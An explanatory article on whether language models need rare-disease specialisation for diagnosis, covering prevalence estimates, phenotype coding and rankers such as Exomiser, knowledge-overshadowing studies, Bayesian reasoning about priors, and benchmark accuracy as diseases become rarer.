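# Do language models need medical specialisation to diagnose rare diseases?

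## Rare diseases, their diagnosis and the ways to tailor a language model

A rare disease affects a very small share of the population, defined in the European Union as no more than 1 person in 2,000. There are thousands of rare diseases, most of them genetic, and a doctor may never see a given one in a whole career. In recent years, researchers have tried using language models to help with diagnosis. These programs learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The user describes the patient, and the model lists possible diseases.

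Some researchers and developers argue that diagnosing rare diseases needs a specialised model, because what a broad model has learned about common conditions outweighs what it has learned about rare ones. Whether they are right depends a good deal on how one defines "specialised", a rare disease, a case and a correct answer.

### How many diseases and how many patients

The European threshold comes from a 1999 regulation on medicines for rare diseases. US law instead defines a rare disease as one that affects fewer than 200,000 people in the country. That was 86 per 100,000 when Congress passed the law in 1983, a looser limit than the European 50 per 100,000. There is no agreed threshold for "ultra-rare" diseases. *Drosophila as a Model for Human Disease* gives 1 in 50,000, while *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues,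 2026) uses the term for diseases that affect 1 person in a million.

*Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases* (Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) counted 6,172 rare diseases in the main European database, 72% of them genetic. Other sources give higher numbers. The World Health Assembly's 2025 resolution refers to more than 7,000, according to PAHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly concludes*, and *A corpus of GA4GH phenopackets* (Danis, Bamshad and colleagues, 2024) refers to over 10,000. The counts differ partly because they depend on where one disease ends and the next begins, which is why *Rare diseases in ICD11* calls the exact number impossible to establish.

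Nguengang Wakap and colleagues estimated that 263 to 446 million people worldwide, or 3.5 to 5.9% of the population, have a rare disease. The two most commonly quoted figures, 300 million and 400 million, fall within that range. The estimate is probably low because it excludes rare cancers and infections and uses data for only about two thirds of the remaining diseases.

These patients are spread very unevenly across diseases. Of the 3,585 diseases in the analysis, 84.5% affect fewer than 1 person in a million, yet 390 diseases account for more than 98% of the patients. A model that could diagnose only those 390 would cover nearly everyone with a rare disease but miss about nine tenths of the diseases. The same model can therefore score quite differently depending on whether a test samples its cases by patient or by disease.

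Estimates of the time to diagnosis also vary. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) puts the average at four to eight years, and Chen, Zhou and colleagues put it at 6.2 years. *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays* (Faye, Crocione and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed figures, from a survey of 6,507 people in 41 European countries. The mean was 4.7 years and the median only about nine months, but a quarter of patients waited more than five years. Some 73% had received at least one wrong diagnosis (the survey's definition includes doctors not taking the symptoms seriously), and 22% had seen eight or more health professionals.

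### One patient, from first visit to genetic test

Take an invented patient, a girl called Mira. When she is four months old her parents tell the family doctor that she does not look at their faces. The doctor thinks her sight may be maturing slowly and asks them to come back. By eight months her eyes drift constantly from side to side, and a paediatrician, suspecting a problem in the brain, orders a scan, which is normal. Only at nineteen months does an eye specialist measure the electrical response of her retina to light, with a test called an electroretinogram, and find none. The hospital record now contains a passage like this:

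> A 19-month-old girl has not followed faces or toys since she was about 4 months old. Her eyes drift from side to side. Both retinas show diffuse pigment change, and an electroretinogram recorded no response. Her hearing is normal, as was a brain MRI at 9 months. Her parents are first cousins, and one uncle has been blind since childhood.

The specialist suspects Leber congenital amaurosis, an inherited disease of the retina that causes severe sight loss from infancy. Variants in many genes can cause it, so the hospital sequences Mira's exome, the part of her DNA that codes for proteins. Cipriani, Pontikos and colleagues (2020) explain in *An Improved Phenotype-Driven Tool for Rare Mendelian Variant Prioritization* that an exome typically shows tens of thousands of differences from the reference genome, of which roughly 10,000 may affect a protein. Software narrows these down to a short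 list. A laboratory then finds the same damaging variant in both of Mira's copies of the *CRB1* gene, checks that each parent carries it once, and confirms the diagnosis when she is two and a half.

The software in the middle of this story cannot use the doctor's prose, so a person or program first has to translate it into phenotype terms. These are standard codes from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a vocabulary of more than 17,000 findings. Mira's description would become the four terms that eye specialists working with Cipriani and colleagues chose for her disease.

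| In the record | HPO term | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Has not followed faces or toys | Visual impairment | HP:0007758 |
| Eyes drift from side to side | Nystagmus | HP:0000639 |
| Diffuse pigment change in both retinas | Retinal dystrophy | HP:0000556 |
| No response on electroretinogram | Undetectable electroretinogram | HP:0000550 |

The ontology is a hierarchy, so each term also implies the broader ones above it. For example, a patient with retinal dystrophy also has an abnormality of the eye. A program can therefore detect similarities between two patients even when their doctors chose different words. However, a bare list of codes omits details such as the order of events, a normal scan or the parents being cousins.

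For the disease side of the comparison, *The Human Phenotype Ontology in 2024* (Gargano, Matentzoglu and colleagues, 2023) reports HPO profiles for more than 8,100 rare diseases. Two catalogues supply the disease names and codes. Orphanet, a network of 37 countries partly funded by the European Commission, keeps an expert-reviewed database of diseases that are rare in Europe, with their prevalence, usual age of onset, inheritance and genes. Online Mendelian Inheritance in Man (OMIM) is an older inventory of human genes and genetic disorders. Most test sets record the correct answer as an Orphanet or OMIM code.

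### How a phenotype ranker scores candidates

Phenotype rankers are the older kind of specialised tool, and language models have to outperform them. They match a patient's findings against curated disease profiles without using a language model. Exomiser, which dates from 2014, uses both the patient's genetic variants and HPO terms.

It begins by discarding variants that are too common, or that do not fit the way the disease would have to be inherited. In the 134 patients whom Cipriani and colleagues studied, this left an average of 474 variants per person. Each remaining variant gets a variant score between 0 and 1, the product of a rarity score and a prediction of how damaging the variant is. The rarity score is

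1.13533 − 0.13533 · e^(100*f*)

where *f* is the highest frequency of the variant in any of the population databases. A variant absent from all of them scores 1, one with a frequency of 1% scores about 0.77, and Exomiser sets anything above 2% to zero.

Exomiser then gives each gene a phenotype score, also between 0 and 1, for how closely the patient's terms resemble the findings recorded for that gene. It compares the terms with those for human diseases linked to the gene, for mice or zebrafish with a fault in the same gene, and for genes whose proteins interact with that gene's protein. It keeps the best match, and halves the score if the inheritance pattern conflicts with the one in OMIM.

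Many methods measure resemblance by weighting each shared term by its information content, usually the negative logarithm of the proportion of diseases that have it, instead of counting all terms equally. With natural logarithms, a finding that occurs in one disease in ten has a weight of 2.3, and one that occurs in one disease in a thousand has a weight of 6.9. Mira's drifting eyes, which are common to many conditions, would therefore count for less than her flat electroretinogram.

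The last step merges the two scores. The original version took their plain average, according to *Improved exome prioritization of disease genes through cross-species phenotype comparison*. Later versions use a logistic regression, a formula whose weights the developers fitted to 10,000 disease-causing and 10,000 harmless variants. One real patient in the study had Usher syndrome type II, which impairs hearing and sight. The correct gene ranked first, with a phenotype score of 0.780, a variant score of 0.924 and a combined score of 0.965.

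Across the 134 patients, all with inherited retinal disease and a known genetic cause, Exomiser ranked the right variants first in 74% and among the top five in 94%. Without the HPO terms, those figures fell to 3% and 27%, so the ranking relied mostly on the description of the patient. Those descriptions were unusually clean because three specialists had written one fixed list of terms for each diagnosis. Rankers also depend on what curators have entered in the database. For one patient with Mira's disease, the right gene ranked only seventh because the database did not yet link it to a human disease. In comparisons with language models, the ranker often gets only HPO terms and no DNA data, which is a harder task than its developers intended.

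### What "specialised" can mean

A general-purpose model, such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1, is trained on broad text and not adapted to medicine. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at the time of a study. A medical model, such as Meditron or Baichuan-M2, has had further training on general medical text. A rare-disease model, such as Yang and colleagues' RareSeek-R1 or Chen, Zhou and colleagues' RaDaR, has had further training on rare-disease cases and texts.

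People use the word "specialised" for medical models, rare-disease models, and general-purpose models that have not been retrained but have access to rare-disease databases and tools. Evidence for one kind of model is not evidence for the others, though papers and product announcements can easily blur the distinction.

Developers have four main ways to tailor a model. One is fine-tuning, which changes the model itself by continuing its training on chosen examples. Because real cases are scarce, the examples often include synthetic cases, which are patient stories that another model writes from a disease's known features. RaDaR's training set has 49,170 published cases and 104,666 synthetic ones.

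In retrieval, a search program finds documents or past cases relevant to the patient and gives them to the model with the question, leaving the model itself unchanged. An early example, *Assessing and Enhancing Large Language Models in Rare Disease Question-answering* (2024), split disease reports from the National Organization for Rare Disorders into passages for retrieval. Accuracy on its 1,360 test questions rose by 8% on average.

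An agentic system has the language model plan steps, call tools, search sources and check its first guesses before it answers. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepRare, which can call more than 40 tools.

A system can also combine several models. In *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale*, Schumacher, Naik and Kannan (2025) trained a small model to read a conversation between doctor and patient and propose up to five rare diseases. A large general-purpose model then decides whether any of them belong in the final list alongside the common possibilities. The tailoring methods can also be combined. RareSeek-R1, for example, uses both fine-tuning and retrieval.

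### Scores and test sets

Most studies report Recall@k, the share of cases in which the right diagnosis is among the system's first k answers. Suppose a model receives five cases and ranks the correct disease first in two, third in one and fifth in another, but does not list it in the last. Recall@1, also called top-1 accuracy, is then 40% (2 out of 5), and Recall@5 is 80% (4 out of 5). Chen, Zhou and colleagues use Recall@5 as their main measure, arguing that the model should give a doctor a short list to consider rather than a verdict.

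Studies also differ in how they decide whether an answer matches the correct diagnosis. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge matches. Yang and colleagues compared Orphanet codes and, in a secondary analysis, accepted a broader parent category as correct. "Top-1" figures from different papers may therefore not measure quite the same thing.

Four kinds of test material recur.

| Test set | Where the cases come from | Size | What a case looks like |
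|---|---|---|---|
| RareBench, main diagnostic task | Public collections and one Beijing hospital | 2,185 cases, 421 diseases | Mostly a list of HPO terms, with a disease code as the answer |
| Phenopacket Store | 959 publications | 6,668 patients, 475 diseases | On average 8 findings present and 12 ruled out, with the diagnosis and the gene variant |
| RareArena, the part held back to test RaDaR | Published case reports | 12,938 cases, 3,727 diseases | Free text, either with early, vague signs or with the decisive evidence |
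| Hospital records | Hospitals' own files | From under 200 to several thousand cases per study | Full clinical notes, much like the passage about Mira but longer |

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RareBench*, assembled the first of these. Its public part has 1,122 cases, and 624 of them come from a single database of metabolic diseases, so an overall score leans heavily on one corner of medicine. Later studies mostly use a subset of about 1,200 cases. (The much larger dataset of 158,666 cases in *RareAlert* (2026) is also called RareBench, but it is a different collection.)

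A phenopacket is a standard computer file that describes one patient. One for a patient with Marfan syndrome, for instance, lists the HPO terms, the code for the disease and the variant in the gene *FBN1*. A tester gives the model the findings but hides the diagnosis and the gene. Hospital notes are messier. Chen, Wang and colleagues reproduce one that describes three months of breathlessness with a swollen face, the results of two heart scans, and a string of symptoms that the patient does not have.

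Zhao and colleagues regard cases taken directly from hospitals as the hardest and cases from research papers as relatively easy, because authors tend to publish typical, well-documented patients. Published cases also risk contamination, since a model may have seen the report, including the diagnosis, during training. *RareLens* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for supplying complete information about each patient and for leaving out people with ordinary illnesses. A test without such people would not penalise a system that diagnosed a rare disease in everyone. RareBench's main diagnostic task contains only rare diseases, though a smaller task mixes 60 rare-disease records with 467 records of common diseases with similar symptoms.

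The dispute over specialisation involves three questions. The first is whether general-purpose models fail on rare diseases, which can be tested by measuring their accuracy as diseases become rarer. The second is why they fail when they do. This is harder to establish, because a model may never have learned about the disease, or may have learned about it and still answer with a more common one. The third is what kind of specialisation helps, and answering it requires comparing a tailored system with a strong general-purpose model on the same cases. Showing that general-purpose models fail would not prove that a new model must be trained, because a model that lacks a fact may do just as well if given the relevant Orphanet page.

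## Why knowledge of common diseases might crowd out rare ones

The case for specialised models starts with broad training data, in which migraine, asthma and heart failure take up far more space than any single rare disease. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) argues that datasets dominated by common conditions give models too little exposure to rare ones, so the models make things up when they suggest diagnoses. *RareAlert* points out that early signs of rare diseases are often vague and overlap with those of common conditions. Most text about such signs links them to something ordinary, so a model trained to predict the likeliest continuation usually does best by naming the common disease. On this view, adding more broad text would bring in more of the same mixture, and the bias will persist until someone trains a model on a different one.

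This argument combines two claims that call for different remedies. The first is that the model never learned the rare disease, or learned too little to recognise it. This is missing knowledge, and the remedy is to supply the facts, either by training on rare-disease texts or by retrieving them when a case comes in. The second is that the model learned the disease and could describe it if asked by name, but gives a more common answer when it has only the patient's findings. More facts would help less with this displaced knowledge, and the remedy has to change how the model weighs what it already knows. Yang and colleagues describe the first stage of RareSeek-R1's training as injecting rare-disease knowledge into DeepSeek-R1, which is a remedy for missing knowledge.

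### When the common disease should win

A preference for common diseases is often correct, and Bayes' theorem shows how strong it should be. Under the theorem, the odds of one disease over another are the odds before any findings (the prior odds) multiplied by how many times more likely each finding is in the first disease than in the second (the likelihood ratio).

Suppose a common disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and a rare one affects 1 in 1,000,000. The prior odds are then 1,000 to 1 in favour of the common disease. A patient has three independent findings, each 15 times more likely in the rare disease. Together, the findings are 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 times more likely in the rare disease, which makes it about 3.4 times as likely as the common one. If the model instead acts as though the prior odds were 10,000 to 1, the same findings leave the common disease about 3 times as likely as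 the rare one.

| Findings so far | Combined likelihood ratio | Prior odds 1,000 to 1 (correct) | Prior odds 10,000 to 1 | Prior odds 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | Common, 67 to 1 | Common, 667 to 1 | Common, 6.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 225 | Common, 4.4 to 1 | Common, 44 to 1 | Rare, 2.3 to 1 |
| 3 | 3,375 | Rare, 3.4 to 1 | Common, 3.0 to 1 | Rare, 34 to 1 |
| 4 | 50,625 | Rare, 51 to 1 | Rare, 5.1 to 1 | Rare, 506 to 1 |

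With only one or two findings, a model is right to name the common disease. Mira's family doctor was in that position when Mira was four months old and had one vague sign, with a harmless explanation that fits many babies. An inflated prior for the common disease distorts the diagnosis only at the third finding, and a fourth would overcome it. The inflated prior therefore delays the rare diagnosis, and it does the most harm when the evidence is good but not overwhelming.

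This calculation simplifies real medicine, because multiplying the ratios is valid only if the findings are independent within each disease, and many are not. Mira's pigment change and flat electroretinogram both come from the same damaged retina, so treating them as independent would count some of the evidence twice. A language model also has no explicit prior to look up, so in the example it only acts "as though" it had one.

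A model with the correct prior can also make the same mistake if it ignores one of the three findings. The other two give a likelihood ratio of 225, which leaves the common disease 4.4 times as likely as the rare one. A reader can't tell from the answer alone whether the model inflated the prior or ignored a finding.

### Knowledge overshadowing

The most direct experiments on displaced knowledge study an error similar to ignoring a clinical finding. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term "knowledge overshadowing" for cases where a question contains several conditions and the model answers as though one of them were absent. They asked OLMo, a model with public training data, for outstanding female AI scientists, and its answer included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. In the training data,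 they counted 431 mentions for men and none for women, so missing knowledge explains this example at least as well as displaced knowledge does.

Their controlled experiments are more informative. They fine-tuned five models, with 410 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on invented facts, such as events with future dates, so the models could not have known the answers beforehand. For each example of a less frequent kind, the training set had 10, 25, 50 or 100 of a more frequent kind. The researchers then asked about the less frequent kind and measured how often the model gave the answer belonging to the more frequent one. They divided this by how often the model recalled the frequent answer when it was correct. On questions about dates, this rate rose from 46% at a ratio of 10 to 1 to just over 70% at 100 to 1 for Llama-2-7B, and from 17% to 26% for the much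 smaller Pythia-410M. Every fact was in the training data, but the models may not have learned them all.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, turned this into a formula. Take two statements that share some words, differ in a few, and end differently, such as "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day". Overshadowing occurs when the model completes "Happy Groundhog" with "Year". The researchers varied three quantities:

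- relative popularity, *P* = *m*/*n*, where *m* and *n* are the numbers of training examples of the frequent and the infrequent kind
- relative length, *L*, which is the length of the shared and distinguishing words together, divided by the length of the distinguishing words alone
- model size, *S*, the number of parameters.

They trained models from scratch on random sequences of tokens, the word fragments that models process, and changed one quantity at a time. The error rate *R*, defined as in the earlier study, followed a log-linear law:

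*R*(*P*) = α log(*P*/*P*ᶜ)

Here α and *P*ᶜ are constants fitted to the data, and the formulas for *L* and *S* have the same shape. Each tenfold increase therefore adds the same amount to the error rate, so going from 2:1 to 20:1 raises it as much as going from 10:1 to 100:1. The researchers used the fitted law to predict error rates in models that they then fine-tuned on ordinary-language tasks. The predictions had an average relative error of 8%.

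The length effect may matter in medicine, because a hospital record can run to pages with only one decisive result. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o put the chance of finding the cat in Schrödinger's box alive at 0% when a short prompt said the cat was dead when it went in. It answered 50% when a longer prompt described the apparatus in more detail but still said the cat was dead.

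Larger models showed more overshadowing in both studies. The proposed explanation is that a larger model compresses its training data more efficiently and so over-generalises, merging the infrequent pattern into the frequent one. The evidence for the size effect is uneven. Within the Pythia family, tested on random sequences in the 2024 study, the average overshadowing rate rose only from 77% at 160 million parameters to 82% at 2.8 billion, and at a ratio of 100 to 1 the smallest model did slightly worse than the largest. Some of the differences between families may come from how their developers trained them.

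None of these experiments involved a diagnosis. The controlled ones used models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters, far smaller than today's frontier models. The researchers could test models like GPT-4o only with individual prompts, because the training data are not public. The facts were random sequences or short statements, mostly in pairs with one competing answer each, whereas a diagnosis may involve a dozen findings and thousands of candidates. Medical texts also devote much space to telling similar diseases apart, unlike the artificial data. No one measured the popularity ratio for a real pair of diseases, and Zhang and colleagues call measuring the popularity of real-world knowledge an open challenge. The law also cannot be extended indefinitely, because Llama-2's error rate on random sequences had already reached 100% at a ratio of 100 to 1. The studies make displacement plausible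 in medicine but do not estimate its size.

### Document counts and recall of facts

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model's accuracy on a fact depends on how many training documents mention it. For a question such as where Dante was born, they counted the documents that contain both "Dante" and "Florence". The accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such documents to over 55% on questions with about 10,000.

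The researchers checked whether questions about obscure facts are simply harder. People given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, once on a full collection of web text and once on the same collection without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Removing the documents sharply reduced accuracy on questions that had many of them, but barely changed it on questions that had few, because the model already did badly on those. This is good evidence that models can recall these facts because the relevant documents were in their training data.

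For rarely mentioned facts, the number of documents containing both the question's subject and its answer predicted accuracy, but the number containing only one of them did not. By analogy, a model may learn less from a thousand pages that name Leber congenital amaurosis in a list of eye diseases than from a few that connect it with a flat electroretinogram.

Kandpal and colleagues doubted that collecting more text would help much. Five large text collections tended to cover the same facts well and the same facts poorly, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers calculated that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on them. They extrapolated that figure from one family of models released in 2022, so it is weak evidence about current models, which differ in much more than size.

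Kandpal and colleagues look at the absolute number of documents, while Zhang and colleagues look at the number relative to a competitor. A model trained on 10,000 good documents about a disease should know about it, but could still favour a similar disease with a million.

### Frequency in text and frequency in patients

Both kinds of count measure text about a disease, which can differ from its prevalence among patients because journals publish case reports when a patient is unusual. A disease with thirty known patients may have a published report for most of them, while very few ordinary colds are written up. Some rare diseases are also famous. Neurofibromatosis type 1 alone accounts for 405 of the 1,167 cases in the less-rare group that Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, drew from the Phenopacket Store.

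The developers of RareArena found no decline in accuracy with prevalence in their own cases, as Jiang and colleagues report. They attributed the differences between diseases to how often PubMed, an index of medical papers, mentions each one. Jiang and colleagues, who do find a decline with prevalence, reply that RareArena's cases come from published reports, the same literature that models train on, so the availability of a case there has little to do with how many patients exist. (*DxDirector* puts the collection at nearly 50,000 cases from PubMed Central, an archive of full papers.)

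To separate the two explanations, Jiang and colleagues needed to know how much text about each disease the models had seen. They could not find this out, so they used the number of patients with the disease in the Phenopacket Store as a substitute. When they compared only diseases with equal numbers of patients there, the average gap in accuracy between less-rare and ultra-rare diseases (here, those affecting fewer than about 1 person in 100,000) was still 15.1 percentage points, compared with 15.9 without this control. Matching diseases in pairs gave a similar gap, but there were only 13 pairs.

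The remaining gap more likely reflects differences in exposure that the substitute missed than an effect of prevalence apart from text. A model never meets patients, so it is hard to see how prevalence could affect it except through what people write, or because the rarest diseases are harder to tell apart. Jiang and colleagues say that their controls limit the exposure explanation but do not eliminate it.

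### Do models know more than they use?

If knowledge is displaced rather than missing, a model should be able to describe diseases that it fails to diagnose. Groza, Marcello and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases*, come closest to testing this. They gave six general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, the names of 10,892 diseases from Orphanet and asked for the main features and genes of each. The median overlap between the models' feature lists and the curated ones, measured as shared terms divided by all terms in either list, was below 0.10 for every model. On a looser measure that gives credit for related terms, the two commercial models scored about 0.55 out of 1. Those two models did better on genes, recovering a little over 60% of the known ones.

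The researchers then replaced the disease profiles in LIRICAL, a phenotype ranker, with ones the models had written, and ran it on more than 8,000 patients. With Claude's profiles, LIRICAL found the right disease about as often as with Orphanet's, but less often than with the standard HPO profiles. When the researchers gave the same patients' findings directly to the models and asked for a diagnosis, the models rarely placed the right disease in their top ten in more than 10% of cases.

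The models could supply useful facts about diseases they could not diagnose, which suggests that missing knowledge is not the whole explanation. This is not yet evidence that common diseases crowded out rare ones, because identifying a disease among thousands from its features is a different task from listing the features of a named disease, and a model could fail at it without any competition from common diseases. Some failures also occurred because the models often named a broad group of diseases where the record gave a numbered subtype. To show crowding out, a study would need to find that when models misdiagnose diseases they can describe, their wrong answers tend to be diseases more common than the correct one.

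Groza and colleagues also found no meaningful correlation between a disease's prevalence and how well the models described it. They conclude that models don't merely mirror how often the web mentions something, but this goes too far because they measured prevalence, not mentions. All the diseases also came from Orphanet, so the study compared rare diseases with rarer ones and included no common diseases such as asthma.

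Jiang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different route. Their own phenotype ranker, working from the same HPO terms, placed more ultra-rare diseases first than the small language models did. Because the input contained the decisive information, they attribute the models' errors to a failure to use evidence rather than a lack of exposure. But the ranker also had a curated profile of every disease, which the models did not. Its success shows that the HPO terms are enough for a system with information about the diseases, but not whether the models had learned enough about them.

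### From crowding out to a remedy

Retrieval is an obvious alternative to training a rare-disease model when the problem is missing knowledge. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia passage containing the answer, their accuracy on rarely mentioned facts rose dramatically. Giving models three paragraphs found by an ordinary keyword search also improved accuracy on facts of every frequency, most of all on rare ones.

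Retrieval is less suited to diagnosis. Unlike the question about Dante, Mira's record doesn't contain the name to search for, which is the name of her disease. A search for "does not follow faces" may well return pages about babies whose sight is maturing slowly, which would reintroduce the original bias towards common conditions.

Fine-tuning can help a model use knowledge of rare diseases that common ones have displaced, because its answers depend on the proportions in its examples. But the same experiments by Zhang and colleagues show that fine-tuning on lopsided examples also creates overshadowing. Collections of rare-disease cases are lopsided too, with 405 patients with neurofibromatosis type 1, for example. A model fine-tuned on such a collection might favour well-known rare diseases over obscure ones, instead of common diseases over rare ones. Developers can counter this by evening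 out the number of cases per disease, for instance with synthetic cases.

It is also possible to correct the balance without any training. Zhang and colleagues developed a method called CoDA that runs a question twice, once in full and once with the neglected words masked. For each possible next word *y* it computes

log *p*(*y* | full question) − log *p*(*y* | masked question)

and favours the words that become likelier when the neglected words are present. On one test of questions about dates, this raised the accuracy of a Llama-2 model from 41% to 65%. Prompting the model to reason step by step lowered it slightly, to 40%, though the same prompt helped on several other tests. A doctor could try more specific prompts, such as asking for rare candidates separately or stating each disease's prevalence, and a separate program could do the Bayesian sum.

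Finally, a better general-purpose model may reduce the problem by itself. The overshadowing studies suggest that scale worsens the problem, but the document-count study suggests that it helps. When Jiang and colleagues tested models on actual patient descriptions, the frontier models did much better on ultra-rare diseases than the small ones, so any extra overshadowing did not outweigh the gains.

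RareSeek-R1 combines fine-tuning with retrieval, so a good result from the whole system would not show that the training was necessary.

### The opposite error

A model tuned to stop overlooking rare diseases can start diagnosing them too often. In the Bayesian example, suppose the tuned model acts as though the prior odds in favour of the common disease were 100 to 1 instead of 1,000 to 1. After two findings, it would favour the rare disease by 2.3 to 1, when the correct odds are 4.4 to 1 for the common disease. More than four in five of the patients it flagged at that point would therefore not have the rare disease.

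Applying CoDA's subtraction to diagnosis without restraint would remove the prior altogether and leave only the likelihood ratio, because the subtraction compares the answers with and without the findings. A single finding would then put the rare disease ahead by 15 to 1, even though the common one is still 67 times more likely.

Even a small error rate produces many misdiagnoses when a disease is common. In the example, 1,000 of a million people have the common disease and one has the rare disease. A model that mistook 2% of the common cases for the rare disease would wrongly diagnose 20 people with it and correctly diagnose at most one.

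A model that assumes prior odds of 100 to 1 would be correct in a specialist clinic where referral has made the rare disease ten times more frequent relative to the common one, but in a family doctor's practice it would make the errors just described. Jiang and colleagues' test set cannot detect these errors because it contains only rare-disease patients.

Jiang and colleagues note that a confident wrong diagnosis can lead to further tests, testing of relatives and genetic counselling. In 7 of the 15 near misses they examined, the system had confused a disease that one faulty gene copy can cause with one that needs two. In those cases, the laboratory would run the right test, but the family would get the wrong estimate of the risk to future children.

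Missing a treatable rare disease can be worse still, so a doctor should not always base the next step on the more likely disease. After two findings, the rare disease in the example still has a probability of about 18%, which may justify a cheap blood test but not a risky biopsy. A model that lists the rare disease second, with its probability, would help the doctor more than one that puts it first or leaves it out.

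## How accuracy changes as diseases become rarer

Language models become less accurate as diseases become rarer, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the model and on how it is measured. Jiang and colleagues, led from the University of Glasgow, made the most detailed measurements, testing 16 language-model set-ups and two phenotype rankers.

The team looked up the Orphanet prevalence of the diagnoses of 10,374 patients in the Phenopacket Store. They classed a disease as ultra-rare if it affects fewer than 1 person in 100,000 and as less-rare if it affects more. By this definition, 4,780 patients had an ultra-rare disease and 1,167 had a less-rare one. Orphanet does not document the prevalence of the other 4,427 patients' diseases, and the team analysed these patients separately. They tested the language models on a random sample of 2,000 patients, 939 of whom had an ultra-rare disease.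 For each patient, the team gave the model only the HPO terms for the findings that were present. The model had to name five diseases in order, with a confidence for each, and a program matched the names to OMIM entries.

| System | Kind | Recall@1, less-rare | Recall@1, ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Small general-purpose model | 40.1% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Small general-purpose model | 40.5% | 4.2% |
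| Llama-3.1-8B | Small general-purpose model | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Medical model | 36.5% | 3.6% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Medical model | 40.5% | 6.7% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | Medical model | 46.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Frontier model | 40.5% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Frontier model | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning | Frontier model | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| The team's own ranker | Phenotype ranker | 31.4% | 25.6% |
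| Exomiser without DNA data | Phenotype ranker | 21.2% | 13.3% |

The team's main group was eight small models that a hospital could run on its own computers. Seven of them scored between 33% and 41% on less-rare diseases, and the eighth, Yi-1.5-9B, scored 7%. None of the eight exceeded 4.6% on ultra-rare diseases. Counting each model's first five answers helped little, as the right disease was among them for at most 8.4% of patients with ultra-rare diseases.

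DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, did far better. Its 22.4% accuracy with reasoning is somewhat inflated, because it returned usable answers for only 849 of the 939 ultra-rare patients, and the missing cases were harder. Counting the missing answers as wrong would lower its accuracy to about 20%. Among patients for whom it returned usable answers both with and without reasoning, reasoning added only 1.9 percentage points.

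### How much of the drop comes from the counting

Averaging over patients exaggerates the small models' drop in accuracy from less-rare to ultra-rare diseases, because these models are good at a few well-known rare diseases but poor at most others. The less-rare group contains only 81 diseases, and five of them, led by neurofibromatosis type 1, account for about 60% of its patients. A model that recognises those five will score well even if it misses most of the other 76. When Jiang and colleagues gave each disease equal weight, the small models' accuracy on less-rare diseases was about 10% instead of about 40%, while their accuracy on ultra-rare diseases hardly changed, at 1.3% to 4.9%. The drop was then about two- to sixfold, instead of roughly 9- to 25-fold.

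The ultra-rare group also combines diseases of different rarity. The team broke down the group's results for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, one of the larger of the eight small models. The model's accuracy was 45.8% for diseases that affect 1 to 9 people in 100,000, 18.2% for those that affect 1 to 9 in a million, and 0.4% (about three of 703 patients) for anything rarer. The accuracy of the team's own phenotype ranker fell from 34.0% to 26.7% to 25.2% over the same three classes.

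The name-matching program was worse at recognising ultra-rare diseases, which often have long names with many variants, but this bias is too small to explain the result. When the team tested the program on alternative disease names, it identified 49.9% of those for less-rare diseases and 39.6% of those for ultra-rare ones. Even if it had recognised only 39.6% of the correct answers for ultra-rare diseases, the best small model's true score would be 11.6% instead of 4.6%.

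It is harder to say whether rarity itself causes the drop in accuracy, because the team's 13 matched pairs of diseases were too few to separate the effect of a disease's prevalence from the effect of how much has been written about it.

The study also cannot measure the drop from common diseases to rare ones, because even its less-rare group consists largely of rare genetic diseases. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* (2026) compares one common disease, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, with one rare disease. Four Chinese models did well on the common disease but substantially worse on the rare one, even with complete information. But because the comparison includes only one disease of each kind, the rare one may have been harder to recognise for reasons other than its rarity.

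### Whether phenotype rankers do better

Jiang and colleagues built a simple phenotype ranker with profiles of 8,553 diseases to test whether ultra-rare diseases lack distinctive findings, which would make them hard for every method to diagnose. The ranker scored 25.6% on ultra-rare diseases, more than five times the score of the best small language model. When the team gave each disease equal weight, the ranker scored higher on ultra-rare diseases (23.3%) than on less-rare ones (12.7%).

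However, the ranker may have had an unfair advantage. For 61% of the ultra-rare patients, the publication that described the patient was also a source for the disease's profile, so the ranker was partly comparing a case with itself. Its uncorrected score was 49.4%. The 25.6% excludes every finding that only the patient's own publication supports. A stricter correction, which excludes every finding that publication mentions, lowers the score to 5.2%. That is probably too low, because it also excludes findings that other publications have established. But the milder correction misses some overlap, because one curator account created 98.7% of the patient records and also contributed about 21,800 entries to the disease profiles.

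To avoid this problem, the team ran the same ranker on 243 ultra-rare patients from three RareBench collections that other groups had curated. It scored 23.0% overall, close to the milder estimate, but its score ranged from 0% on one collection to 53.8% on another.

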